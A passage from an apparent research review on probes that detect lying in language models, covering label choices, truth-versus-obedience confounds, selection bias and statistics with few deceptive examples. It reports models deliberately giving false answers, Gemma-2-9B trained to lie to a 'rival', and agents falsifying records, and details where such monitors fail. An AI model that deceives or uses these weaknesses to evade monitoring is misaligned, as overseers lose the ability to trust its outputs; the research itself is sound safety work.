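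Smith and colleagues also question the labels for hazardous multiple-choice questions. In an earlier version of these questions, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. The answer was intentionally false, but the model didn't hide this from the user. A larger model might have given the same wrong letter without the explanation.

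Other doubts concern the assumption that a model has beliefs for probes to find. Levinstein and Herrmann raised empirical and conceptual objections in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the paper showed that earlier truth probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that tracked belief should reverse its answer when a statement is negated.

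Even a model that behaves as if it has beliefs might not represent lying in any consistent way. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. The program may find each attack by searching through moves, without any component that represents that kind of attack. If a model's lies come from separate processes in different situations, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on some of them to work on the rest.

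### Whose belief counts

Researchers must choose whether to judge a model's role-played answers against the character's beliefs or the model's own. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the model's *default belief*, the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five such answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the model's default belief was correct. Then they had the model answer as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A judge model checked the answers, and the first author reviewed them all.

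In the original data, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by inserting both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, a user might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

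| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false answers to one prompt (Cundy) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
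| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the last test, apparently because they treated obedience as a sign of truth. The exception scored only 0.20 on the original prompts. The new probe scored perfectly, but von Klinski and colleagues had designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its results on the characters are better evidence because it had not trained on them.

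Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on this test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

The labels are accurate for the belief the researchers chose. They chose it because users see the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for writing it. Someone who wanted to detect insincerity might prefer the character's belief, which would flip every label under the shared prompt and change an AUROC of A to 1 − A. The AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe would rise from 0.33 to 0.67, and that of the new probe would fall from 0.98 to 0.02.

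### Labels that coincide

Truth and obedience are easy to confuse because language models are usually prompted to tell the truth. Jayabahu studied this problem using a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
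| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains one probe to predict the secret bit and another to predict the rewarded answer, using only conversations with allies. Both probes receive the same activations and the same labels, so they are the same probe. With rivals the two labels are always opposite, and therefore

AUROC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on the model's final layer in conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the rewarded answer. When Jayabahu trained a truth probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same test activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped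 representing it.

That result shows that the truth was still recoverable, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Reversing the first probe's scores would also have worked on rivals but failed on allies.

When two labels coincide in the training data, a probe may learn to track either one. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the value of the bit. Truth probes trained on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their conversations with rivals, which suggests that the probes tracked the bit rather than the answer.

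Cross-validation cannot show which state a probe detects if all the data come from conversations with allies. In another experiment, Jayabahu varied the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B and tested two probes under one set of instructions. One probe had been trained under those instructions and the other under different ones. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Calibrating a detector on agreed cases, as researchers did with the brain-complexity index, therefore works only if those cases separate the intended state from other states the detector might be tracking.

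The system prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas with a stated bit it had succeeded by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, no model reliably lied to rivals in this version.

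The information may also have no effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu shifted the activations of the always-lying Gemma model along the truth probe's direction, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Another limitation is that training on both listeners requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

### One probe or several

Different kinds of deception may need different probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

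| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | In advance | 0.689 | |
| One general probe | Best average on separate examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| A different probe for each dataset | Best score on that dataset's test examples | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last gain overstates what a user would get, because the researchers chose each best-scoring probe using the same examples they reported its score on. A search for the best EEG settings can have the same bias. Suppose 23 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and a researcher tests them on 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers. The highest measured AUROC would average about 0.77 if the probes' errors were independent, and about 0.75 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for probes tested on the same answers.

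Natarajan and colleagues present the 0.108 gain as an upper limit. Some of it is probably real, because on one part of MASK, a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, far more than chance should add unless the dataset was very small. They also report that on synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the standard probe. A fairer test on the ten datasets would pick each probe using half of the examples and score it on the other half.

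Even then, the comparison would apply only to a developer who knew which kind of deception to expect. A developer who didn't know could run all the probes at once, but each probe would add false alarms.

### Ten deceptive examples

A developer monitoring a well-behaved model may have thousands of honest answers and only a few confirmed deceptive ones. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on 10 positives and 1,000 negatives. For each positive, one can calculate the share of negatives it outscores, and the AUROC is the average of those ten shares. Its precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of positives. When negatives are plentiful, an approximation that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 simplifies to

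standard error ≈ √{[2A² / (1 + A) − A²] / n},

where A is the AUROC and n the number of positives. Here it gives √(0.0426 / 10), or 0.065. A 95% interval would run from about 0.77 to the maximum of 1. The table uses the full version of their formula.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
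| 10 | 10,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.021 |

Collecting a hundred times as many honest answers barely changes the result. The share of deceptive answers a probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. If a probe catches 6 of 10 deceptive answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The bootstrap can hide this uncertainty. If all ten positives outscore every negative, they also do so in every resample, so the interval runs from 1.000 to 1.000. But the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same limit used for the brain-complexity index.

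One wrong label also matters more when there are so few. If one of the ten positives is really a randomly chosen honest answer, it outscores half of the negatives on average. The expected AUROC falls to

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86.

If the mislabelled answer is instead role-play that the probe scores above everything else, the result is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.91. A probe that gives role-play high scores would look slightly better because someone mistook role-play for deception.

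*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines how to train probes with few positive examples. In one experiment with 1 to 10 dishonest answers from MASK, adding 340 honest answers instead of an equal number raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 for the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 dishonest answers, the gain was only 0.007.

The researchers tested these probes on equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers, so dishonest examples were scarce only in training. The balanced test makes the comparison more precise, but a developer with ten dishonest examples would have to divide them between training and testing. As with polygraph screening, a balanced test also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If a probe flags half of the dishonest answers and 1% of the honest ones, 98% of its alarms are correct in a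 balanced test, but only about 5% are correct when one answer in 1,000 is dishonest.

### How recent studies made their labels

Some researchers collect examples of deception by asking a model to produce them. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) told models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and labelled the arguments for wrong answers deceptive. Their best probes were over 90% accurate. But the models were following instructions when they argued for wrong answers, and the researchers doubt that this captures true deception. A probe could also succeed just by recognising that an argument reaches the wrong conclusion.

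Other studies avoid the question of belief by creating the labelled condition themselves. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote a program that generates multi-step arithmetic problems and inserts a known error into some of the earlier steps, so nobody has to judge whether an error is present. A probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98 on each of five model variants. The probes still detected the errors under a stricter cross-validation in which each fold held out all versions of a problem.

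The same probe was close to chance at predicting which of the errors would lead to a wrong final answer. It therefore seemed accurate or inaccurate depending on whether the labels recorded the presence of an error or its consequences. Goel and colleagues describe the result as a gap between what a model knows and what it says. However, most of the probe's success at the last token appeared after a single layer, which seems early for a model to have checked the arithmetic. The probe may have relied partly on unusual numbers or units, although the researchers report that it also worked on types of error it wasn't trained on.

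*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents, comes closer to practical monitoring. Its labels mark trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) judged to contain falsification. A probe for these trajectories had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of them when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

The high AUROC is compatible with the low detection rate because a positive case that outscores 98% of the negatives adds almost as much to the AUROC as one that outscores them all. However, it still falls below a cut-off that flags only 1% of negatives. The false-alarm rate is also per turn, so a rate of 1% gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 neutral turns, if the turns are independent.

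The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the recorded trajectories. The probe may therefore be useful for reviewing transcripts, but its score is not evidence about Gemini's internal state when it produced them. Such evidence would require comparing a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the answers with a probe on those of a second model reading the same text. If the two probes did equally well, the signal would probably be in the transcript.
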